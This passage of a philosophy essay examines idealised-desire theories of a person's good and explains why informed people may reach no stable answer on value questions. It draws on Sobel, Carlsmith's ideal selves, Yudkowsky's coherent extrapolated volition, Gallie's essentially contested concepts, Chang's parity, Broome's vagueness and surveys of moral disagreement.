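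Under these rules, order determines which career scores higher only for people whose sensitivity starts between about 3.3 and 6.7. If Elena's had started at 8, nursing would have scored higher in both orders, by 9 to 5.5 and by 7 to 6. This suggests that idealisation could work for people with a strong inclination one way and fail for those who are torn, who are also the people most likely to want it.

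### Asking for less than full information

The obvious way to defend the theory is to require less knowledge. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts in which the person knows everything about her options. They might not apply if she had to know only what she is capable of knowing, and Murphy also thinks a more modest condition might avoid them. But a modest condition has to specify which facts she learns and, in Elena's case, which career she learns about first.

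Other replies keep the judge fully informed but allow the judge to make mistakes. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument on the website LessWrong, says the argument assumes that the ideal judge never errs. It reports Stephen Campbell's view that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, like people's rankings of ice cream flavours. This reply works if the order of sampling only adds a little noise to a verdict that already exists. In Elena's case, there is no verdict apart from the one the order produces.

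The same page describes Anton Tupa's proposal that a judge could assess a life flawlessly without taking up the point of view of the person living it. If he is right, the judge never has to sample anything, and the problem of order disappears. However, Lewis and others required vivid imagination because they thought factual knowledge alone leaves something out, so Tupa has to deny that the missing part matters to the evaluation.

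Finally, we could accept that some lives have no determinate ranking. If some of Elena's informed selves recommend nursing and others recommend closing companies, the two careers may be incomparable for her. The theory would still rank both above a life spent in prison. Sobel seems untroubled by leaving some questions open. In 2009 he still considered informed-desire accounts of well-being the most plausible available, despite having made one of the main objections to them.

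### Advice from someone who has changed

Information and experience may change a person so much that her ideal self no longer shares her concerns, but Rosati thinks a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. For example, an ideal self advising a tactless person needs empathy to understand how much her remarks hurt her friends. If the actual person has no empathy, she may care no more about this advice than someone who hates chocolate cares which dessert an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would order.

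Shemmer gives the example of an ideal self who undergoes a religious conversion. His information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. He now wants his actual self to convert too, but the actual self has no good reason to do so.

Railton's advisor was supposed to prevent this kind of mismatch by considering what would suit the actual person. Shemmer replies that Railton gives the advisor no standard for doing so. An advisor who wants leisure for himself but hard labour for his actual self may just have a perverse wish to see that self suffer. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and "good for someone" is the term being defined.

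Shemmer therefore suggests that the actual person must be able, in principle, to reasonably accept the advice. If he can't follow the reasons himself, someone he has good reason to trust must be able to. This would rule out the converted self's advice. But Shemmer argues that a theory with this restriction no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by a person's good.

Some changes don't alienate a person from her ideal self. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of what motivates her. If she already wishes she were more sympathetic, advice from a more sympathetic version of herself appeals to something she cares about. Sobel makes a similar point with a parent who tells a child, "try it, you might like it." A child who would enjoy butter pecan ice cream already has a connection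 to it, even if she has never wanted any.

Both replies are convincing when the actual person would recognise the change as an improvement, or at least as a discovery about her tastes. They don't help when she would dread the change beforehand and welcome it afterwards, because her earlier and later selves would disagree about whether the ideal self is better informed or just different.

### Why idealise at all

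David Enoch raised a question in 2005 that remains even if these problems can be solved. He asked why anyone who thinks attitudes create value should want to improve the attitudes first. He compared the procedure to reading a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery because the watch can get the time wrong. If the reading *made* it that time, the watch would always be correct, and this reason for charging it would disappear. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, there seems to be no independent fact that her uninformed desires could get wrong.

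A subjectivist, who thinks a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, could answer that relying on actual desires gives absurd results, since people sometimes want to marry partners who will make them miserable. Enoch grants that idealised desires fit our convictions better, but he thinks adopting them for that reason alone is ad hoc. Lewis could point out that, in ordinary practice, people who are unsure whether something is good try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find. He makes an exception for subjectivists who openly set out to revise ordinary thinking about value, as several leading subjectivists do.

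Sobel answers that there is an independent fact to get right, but it is a fact about what the option would be like, not about its value. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart and imagines a happy life with him does not, in a sense, want the marriage she would actually have. Correct information directs her desire at the real option, and that desire can then determine whether the option is good for her.

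He illustrates this with a test to find someone's favourite ice cream flavour. A careful tester would have the person cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoiled the first one. The tester can design all this without knowing which flavour should win.

Enoch answered again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's reply still seems right. It gives subjectivists a reason to correct ignorance that doesn't depend on already knowing what is good, though it doesn't justify every condition in the theories above. A forecast can be accurate without Firth's absence of emotion or Smith's coherence among desires, so those conditions need a different defence. Dorsey also thinks that subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

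The answer also depends on whether the forecast is possible, which Sobel questioned in 1994. He accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that its forecast is inaccurate. The ice cream test works because a glass of water restores the taster's palate, but nothing comparable restores Elena's character after a career in nursing.

In the disease problem, someone could know exactly what would happen to all 600 people and still prefer the sure programme when thinking about the survivors and the gamble when thinking about the dead. The conflict doesn't come from a missing forecast, because both preferences are based on an accurate understanding of the programmes.

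### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious version of idealisation, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for a future superintelligent AI, covers all of humanity. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

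The AI would work out what people would want under better conditions, each of which corrects a different fault:

- **Knowing more** corrects mistakes of fact, like Fred's guess about the boxes.
- **Thinking faster** reveals better options. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler method after another week's thought.
- **Being more the people they wish they were** removes motives that they reject. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and wants to become a better man, his volition doesn't include the murder.
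- **Having grown up further together** avoids conclusions that people would reach only by thinking alone.

People would also have a say in how the AI extrapolated and interpreted their wishes.

Yudkowsky named three problems he expected with extrapolation. *Spread* means the extrapolation could lead to several outcomes, *muddle* means a person's wishes contradict one another, and *distance* means the result would be hard to explain to the person as she is now. Elena's result would have spread, because it depends on which career she samples first. When people's extrapolated wishes diverge like this, the AI should leave the options open and wait for them to decide.

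The AI would weigh people's preferences by strength and clarity as well as number, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. It would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that may be a good reason to stop anyone destroying all the cheesecakes, but it may not be a reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

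This caution is an advantage over theories that assume a single ideal answer. It also shows how many value judgements someone has to make before the procedure starts, such as how strongly to weigh the intensity of wishes against the number of people who hold them, and how much more agreement an action needs than a veto. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated wishes revise the procedure, but the initial version influences which revisions people would want. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The page lists the possibility that human values do not converge among the main problems with the idea.

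### Choosing among ideal selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had long found it plausible that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. In 2021 he examined what happens if idealised judgements don't converge, even for one person. He worried that there are many ways to idealise a person and no neutral way to choose among them.

A novel could contain no false statements or logical errors and still regularly turn altruists into egoists. An altruist who reads everything will at first think that this novel would corrupt her, but after reading it she will think that it opened her eyes. On a realist view, one of these judgements may be correct. If her idealised attitudes determine what is valuable, the answer depends on whether the idealising procedure includes reading the novel.

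Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the procedure:

- **By the facts alone.** Full information seems neutral, but it doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between a person's values. Preferring a calm judge to a passionate one, or an empathetic judge to a detached one, already requires a value judgement. A mind that could hold all the facts might also be unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which passionately recommends a universe of tiny machines reflecting light, for reasons that he could never understand.
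- **By what the person now thinks about procedures.** She may have conflicting views about these too. This option would also make her current opinion of the best procedure infallible, while treating all her other opinions as open to correction.
- **By what her idealised self would think about procedures.** This is circular, since it already needs an idealised self. Many procedures would also approve of themselves. If one of them turned her into someone who cared only about paperclips, she would probably be grateful for it.

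The procedures would surely agree on some questions, and one can hope they agree on most. Partial agreement is enough to condemn some choices. Carlsmith doubts that many of his plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can safely regard doing so as a mistake. Agreement is least likely on questions where thoughtful people already disagree.

He concludes that an idealised self has only as much authority as a person chooses to give it. He prefers to treat such selves as advisors and trusts them less as they become harder to understand. He also thinks some choices create a person's values instead of discovering them. Sobel's argument limits this view, at least for a person's own good, because there is a reason to prefer desires based on accurate information whatever she thinks of the procedure. But Elena's two ideal selves are equally well informed, and one recommends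 nursing while the other recommends closing companies. At 25 she has to decide which of them to listen to, if either.

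## Contested values where no stable answer exists

Elena's two informed selves disagree about her career, and more information would not make them agree. There may be no fact about which career is better for her. But people also fail to reach a stable answer for other reasons, and in some of those cases an answer still exists.

Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Any of five things could have made his choice hard:

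- He doesn't know the relevant facts. If he knew whether he would get to Britain alive, he might decide at once.
- He is torn between values. He cares about his mother and about his country, and has never had to decide which matters more.
- He relies on a concept whose proper use people dispute. He wants to be a good patriot, but his friends disagree about whether a patriot has to fight.
- The word "better" is vague. Leaving is better than staying if the crossing is safe and worse if it is nearly suicidal, but there may be no exact level of danger at which it stops being better.
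- The options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some options of this kind can be compared after all, and calls them "on a par".

Several of these can be true at once. Better evidence about the crossing would settle the facts but might not resolve the other difficulties.

### Concepts that people keep disputing

People can agree on every fact about an election and still disagree about whether it was democratic. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes of this kind never end but are still rational. He imagined a bowling game with no scores or judges, in which the team that plays best counts as "the champions". One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win over the others.

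An essentially contested concept, in Gallie's sense, meets seven conditions:

1. It praises some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and understands something of their criteria.
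6. All sides trace their use to a shared example whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to preserve or improve the achievement.

Gallie added the last two conditions to exclude confusion, where people use one word for two different things and would stop arguing if they noticed. One of his examples is democracy. Some people take it to mean mainly that a majority can remove the government, others that all citizens have an equal chance of holding office, and others that citizens take an active part in politics. All three groups claim to continue the same long tradition of revolt against inequality. He was less sure about the seventh condition, because competition over the word "democracy" might only inflame conflicts between nations.

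No general principle decides which side uses a contested concept best, but Gallie thought arguments could still have force. Suppose a woman supports a bowling team that specialises in direction, but already half admires fast bowling. A brilliant display of speed by another team wins her over, while firmer supporters are impressed but don't change sides. Her change is reasonable given what she already valued, although Gallie conceded that nobody can fully justify the differences in attitude behind the dispute.

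*When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) applies the idea to medical education, where committees argue about "professionalism" with evidence and passion and rarely agree. People tend to respond by asking for better data or sharper definitions, but a sharper definition can amount to taking a side. Gallie thought "social justice" had two popular meanings, one based on rewarding merit and the other on cooperating so that everyone can live a worthwhile life. If a health ministry asks which of two programmes is fairer and defines "fairer" as "does more for those in greatest need", it will probably get more uniform answers, but only because it has already chosen between the two meanings.

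### The small-improvement test

Suppose a woman compares a particular career in corporate law with one in philosophy and thinks that neither is better. They might simply be equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes a way to test this, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The same legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
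3. The improved legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The improved legal career would therefore be better than the philosophical one.
5. It isn't, so the original careers were not equally good. Since neither was better, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

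If both careers scored 70 out of 100, for example, improving one by even a tenth of a point would put it ahead. The test works only if she notices the improvement and cares about it, so a researcher should check that she prefers the legal career with the extra $1,000 to the same career without it.

The obvious reply is that she doesn't know which career is better. One may be better by more than $1,000 can make up for, or the two may be equal and she can't tell. Either way, she could be as unsure after the improvement as before it, and steps 1 and 3 would reflect her uncertainty rather than a fact about the careers.

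Chang answers that in some comparisons there is nothing left to find out. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea knows how each tastes to her. If she judges that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee, it is hard to say what she has missed. Chang also describes a committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither is more talented. Its members don't feel unsure, because they think the evidence supports that conclusion.

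The committee is the weaker example, because philosophers showed order effects even when they felt settled. If the committee had read the candidates' work in the opposite order, it might have felt just as sure that one of them was better.

Another of Chang's arguments doesn't depend on any particular verdict. A legal career that pays badly enough is clearly worse than the philosophical one, and raising its salary a dollar at a time eventually makes it clearly better. Chang assumes that a single dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one, so at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because 50 cents more would then make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse. Those two salaries are only a dollar apart, so the assumption rules this out.

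Someone who blames ignorance can deny the assumption and say that one particular dollar does make the difference, although nobody could ever discover which. This is as hard to believe as the claim that losing one particular hair makes a man bald, yet men do go bald one hair at a time. The similarity suggests that the trouble might be that "better" is a vague word, like "bald".

### Vagueness or a fourth relation

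The philosopher John Broome holds in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that all such cases are borderline cases of a vague comparison. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a vague word has many acceptable exact meanings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true under all of them. Suppose that under one exact meaning of "better", leaving France is better than staying when the risk of death is below 20%, and under another, when it is below 30%. At a 10% risk, leaving is better under both. At 25%, it is better under only the second, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse.

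When "better" is vague, each exact meaning of it still makes one option better or the two equally good, but it may be unclear which meaning applies. Cutting the risk of one option from 25% to 24% doesn't remove this vagueness, so vagueness can explain why a small improvement often fails to settle a choice. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the small-improvement test cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

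Broome used to rely on a principle that ruled out incomparability. He thought that if staying is definitely not better than leaving, but leaving might be better than staying, then leaving is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who would rather holiday in any large country than in any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So for him Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland. By Broome's principle France would definitely be better, but that would require France to be definitely large.

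Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but he puts more weight on another argument. As the crossing gets safer, the case for leaving should grow steadily stronger. Vagueness allows for this, because leaving becomes better under more of the exact meanings. If leaving and staying were truly incomparable over a range of risks, a fairly safe crossing would compare with staying no differently from a fairly dangerous one, since neither would be better or worse than staying.

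Chang objects that people may settle borderline cases arbitrarily but not hard comparisons of value. A clerk filing a borderline man under "bald" or "not bald" can toss a coin, and does not really disagree with a colleague who files him the other way. It would be absurd to toss a coin to decide whether keeping a promise is morally better than making many people happy. Chang considers the reply that value words are essentially contested, so even their borderline cases stay open to argument. She answers that this would be a new kind of vagueness, which would need explaining. That is a fair demand, but it also applies to her own proposal that two things can compare in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal.

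Chang argues that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the hopeless "Talentlessi", each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that such a small change can't make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If none of the usual three relations holds between them, a fourth must, and she calls it parity.

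Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this resembles the paradox in which removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy a heap. The step from one sculptor to the next may seem safe only because vagueness hides where it fails.

The difference between incomparability and parity matters most to people who accept Chang's view of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, she thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, which is true of parity but not of incomparability. Others think it is enough that the chosen option isn't worse than another, in which case the student may stay or go whether the options are on a par or incomparable.

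### What a pattern of answers can reveal

A researcher could ask people to compare options, then ask them again in different words, again a week later, and again with one option slightly improved. The table gives the predicted answers under each explanation, not experimental results. The last row adds ordinary equality for comparison.

| Why there is no stable answer | Different wording | A week later | Slight improvement to one option |
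|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are in dispute | Little change, unless the wording seems to carry information | Little change without new evidence | People who don't know usually still don't know |
| People are torn between their own values | Answers follow the value that the wording brings to mind | Answers may change | Rarely decides the matter |
| The concept is contested | Specifying one meaning changes many answers | Each person is steady, but people disagree with one another | Converts few committed people |
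| The comparison is vague | Clear cases stay the same and borderline ones may change | The same | The case for the improved option gets gradually stronger |
| The options are incomparable or on a par | "Neither" stays the same, but a forced choice may change | The same | No change unless the improvement is large |
| The options are equally good | "Equal" stays the same, but a forced choice may change | The same | Decides the matter if people notice it |

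Some of these explanations are fairly easy to tell apart. Researchers can give everyone the same trusted facts and see whether the dispute ends. A single survey can show a 50–50 split whether people hold firm opposing views or waver between the two, but asking the same people twice can distinguish these cases. If people notice a small improvement to one option and still can't choose, they probably didn't think the options were exactly equal.

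Vagueness and incomparability are much harder to tell apart. As one option improves, the case for it should in principle strengthen gradually if the comparison is vague, and stay flat for a while if the options are incomparable. But if 100 people each have a flat stretch that ends at a different salary, the share who prefer the legal career will rise gradually with the salary, even though no individual's judgement changes gradually. Testing one person at a time would avoid this problem, but people change some answers at random from week to week, which would blur the edges of any flat stretch.

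Incomparability and parity predict the same survey responses because they differ about what it is rational to choose, not about what people will say. An exact ranking that nobody can discover would also produce these responses, and so might a preference that people construct only when asked. A survey can therefore show that people don't have an answer to a value question and that the usual remedies haven't helped them find one, but it can't show that no answer exists.

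### How far informed people disagree

People who know the arguments well might be expected to agree more. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report on a survey of professional philosophers that they first ran in 2009. The follow-up, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. The approximate shares who accepted or leaned towards each view were:

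| Question | More common view | Less common view |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley: 63% | Don't divert it: 13% |
| Footbridge | Don't push the man: 56% | Push him: 22% |
| Metaethics | Moral realism: 62% | Moral anti-realism: 26% |

The rest gave other answers, for example that they were undecided or that the question was unclear. The trolley cases state all the facts, so factual disputes can explain little of the disagreement, unless some philosophers doubted that one man's body could stop a trolley. The percentages don't show whether those who answered were convinced or torn. The order of the cases affects philosophers' verdicts on Switch, so a questionnaire with a different order might have produced a somewhat different split.

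In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published answers to three trolley cases from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people accepted diverting the trolley most often, using the looping track less often, and pushing the man least often. The share who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries. People around the world therefore seem to agree on which sacrifices are harder to accept, but not on whether to make them. The participants volunteered through a website, so they don't represent their countries, but the same order in so many places is unlikely to be an accident.

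Awad and colleagues also found more opposition to sacrifice in countries where people have fewer opportunities to form new relationships. They suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone signals that one is a trustworthy friend, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. If they are right, some of the disagreement comes from social incentives that have no obvious bearing on what is right, and people might agree more if they could set those incentives aside.

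### Whether ideal conditions would end disagreement

Michael Smith expected fully rational people to converge, and pointed out that argument had already helped end entrenched disputes about slavery, workers' rights and the position of women. He thought many of today's disputes persist because some people defer to authority instead of reasoning freely. If rational people would not converge, there would be no reasons that apply to everyone, and all moral claims, as he understood them, would be false.

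In 2008 John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that some moral disagreement would probably persist even without factual mistakes, self-interest, irrationality or differences in background beliefs. They accepted that a disagreement supports this view only if none of these explains it. Their main example came from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on honour in the United States. In one experiment, businesses received a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man. The man had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to a fight. Businesses in the South and West sent more sympathetic replies than those in the North. When the applicant admitted stealing cars instead, the regions responded alike.

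Doris and Plakias saw no sign that Southerners were less rational or worse informed than Northerners, so they thought the two groups might really value honour differently. But the difference could rest partly on beliefs about facts. Nisbett and Cohen traced the culture of honour to herding communities with little law enforcement, where a reputation for toughness deterred thieves. A Southerner who believes an unanswered insult invites worse attacks disagrees with a Northerner about consequences as well as values.

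Nobody can observe fully rational people, so both sides have to extrapolate. Smith's historical cases show that deep disagreements can end, but slavery in the United States ended through war as well as argument. The research on honour shows a difference between ordinary employers who had not examined each other's reasons. Deliberative polls bring opinions closer together without making them unanimous, but a weekend of discussion also falls short of ideal conditions. It seems safest to expect that fully rational people would agree on many questions, and to leave open whether they would agree on cases like Footbridge.

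Suppose that some disagreement would last for ever. Philosophers would draw different conclusions from it:

- A moral realist can say that at least one side is wrong, or that the moral fact is that neither option is better. Realism itself survives, but the realist has to explain why careful reflection never corrects the mistake, and people on both sides have some reason to be less confident.
- A relativist concludes that each side can be right by its own standards. This explains why the dispute doesn't end, but makes it hard to say what the dispute is about. Someone who says "pushing is wrong" doesn't seem to mean only that her own standards forbid it.
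- A constructivist holds that correct answers are those that people would reach by a suitable procedure of reasoning from a practical point of view. If people start from their own values, as Sharon Street proposes, they may correctly reach different answers. If the procedure has to produce principles that everyone can accept, as Rawls wanted for basic institutions, lasting disagreement may mean that it gives no answer to that question.

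Since philosophers also disagree about metaethics, anyone with a decision to make can't wait for them to settle which conclusion is right.

### Ranking only what every view ranks

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people can often decide well without ranking every option. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he describes three children who quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob has no toys, and Carla made it. Anne would get the flute on grounds of usefulness, Bob on grounds of need, and Carla on grounds of ownership. Sen doubted that reasoning would rule out all but one of these principles. But locking the flute in a cupboard is worse than giving it to any of the children on at least one principle, and better on none. This gives a partial ranking, with the cupboard last and the three children unranked against each other.

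Sen's rule for such a ranking is to choose any option that isn't worse than another available one. This rules out the cupboard without anyone having to prove that one child has the best claim. The rule can also be enough to condemn a famine or a massacre, which is worse than the available alternatives on every serious view.

A partial ranking covers fewer comparisons as it includes more points of view, just as Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks fewer options as it counts more frames. Someone also has to decide which views to include, and a single eccentric view can remove a comparison that everybody else accepts. Chang gives the example of economists who refuse to weigh one person's well-being against another's. They can't rank an outcome that gives two people 10 and 9 units of well-being against one that gives them 9 and 10. They can rank 10 and 10 above both, since one person gains and nobody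 loses. But they also can't rank 10 and 9 against 9 and 1,000, which most people would find much easier to compare.

A series of choices can also go wrong even though each one seems acceptable. Broome imagines that Sartre's student first has the chance to make a fairly safe crossing but decides to stay. The next day only a more dangerous crossing is available, and he takes it. Neither crossing is definitely better or worse than staying, so a partial ranking permits both decisions. Yet he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one.

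Chang's account suggests that he could avoid this by committing himself to his mother, which would give him a new reason to stay the next day. Broome replies that people often drift into a choice without committing themselves to it. He thinks vagueness explains the mistake better. Under every exact meaning of "better", either the safer crossing was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous crossing. So at least one of the decisions was wrong, although there may be no answer to which one. A public body can guard against the same mistake by recording the options it has rejected and comparing new ones with them.

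### Reporting the spread, and fair procedures

A ministry can report how opinion divides, including ties and people with no settled view, instead of looking for one public preference. This preserves minority arguments that an average would hide. Gallie thought that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would treat rival uses of it as a lasting source of criticism, which should improve their own arguments. He also warned that people who gave up hope of persuading their opponents might decide to crush them.

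The ministry can't determine what to fund from a spread of opinion. Readers may also wrongly assume that the largest group is the most likely to be right. The size of each group depends partly on how the question is worded, so the ministry would have to publish the results for each wording, which would make the report more transparent but harder to use.

A committee can still reach a decision through a fair procedure, such as voting, taking turns or drawing lots, and the losers may accept the result because they had an equal chance of getting their way. Drawing lots to decide what to do avoids Chang's objection, because nobody has to pretend that the draw identified the better option. But if one option is better and people don't know it yet, drawing lots means losing whatever they could have gained by investigating further.

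Voting can make the outcome depend on order again. Suppose three officials rank three programmes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they vote on two programmes at a time and keep the winner, the programme that enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome. People may also disagree about a procedure's fairness for the same reasons they disagree about the programmes, since fairness is close to social justice, which Gallie classed as a contested concept.

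Many organisations use a simpler procedure and ask a yes-or-no question. Gallie recognised that life often forces people to take sides, and the student does have to stay or go. But a survey that forces an answer can create a preference that nobody had. It would be a mistake to record a "no" to "Is programme A better than programme B?" as support for B, because the respondent may think that B is better, that the two are equally good, or that neither is better even though they aren't equal.

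The wording can also change the result even when nobody with a settled view changes their mind. Suppose that 30% of people firmly favour programme A, 25% firmly favour programme B and 45% have no ranking. If the ministry makes everyone choose, and two-thirds of the undecided follow the wording while the rest choose the other programme, A wins with 60% when the wording favours it and loses with 45% when the wording favours B. If the ministry offered "no settled view" as an option, it would learn that neither programme has majority support. It may still have to fund one of them, but it would have to defend the choice as its own instead of attributing it to the public.
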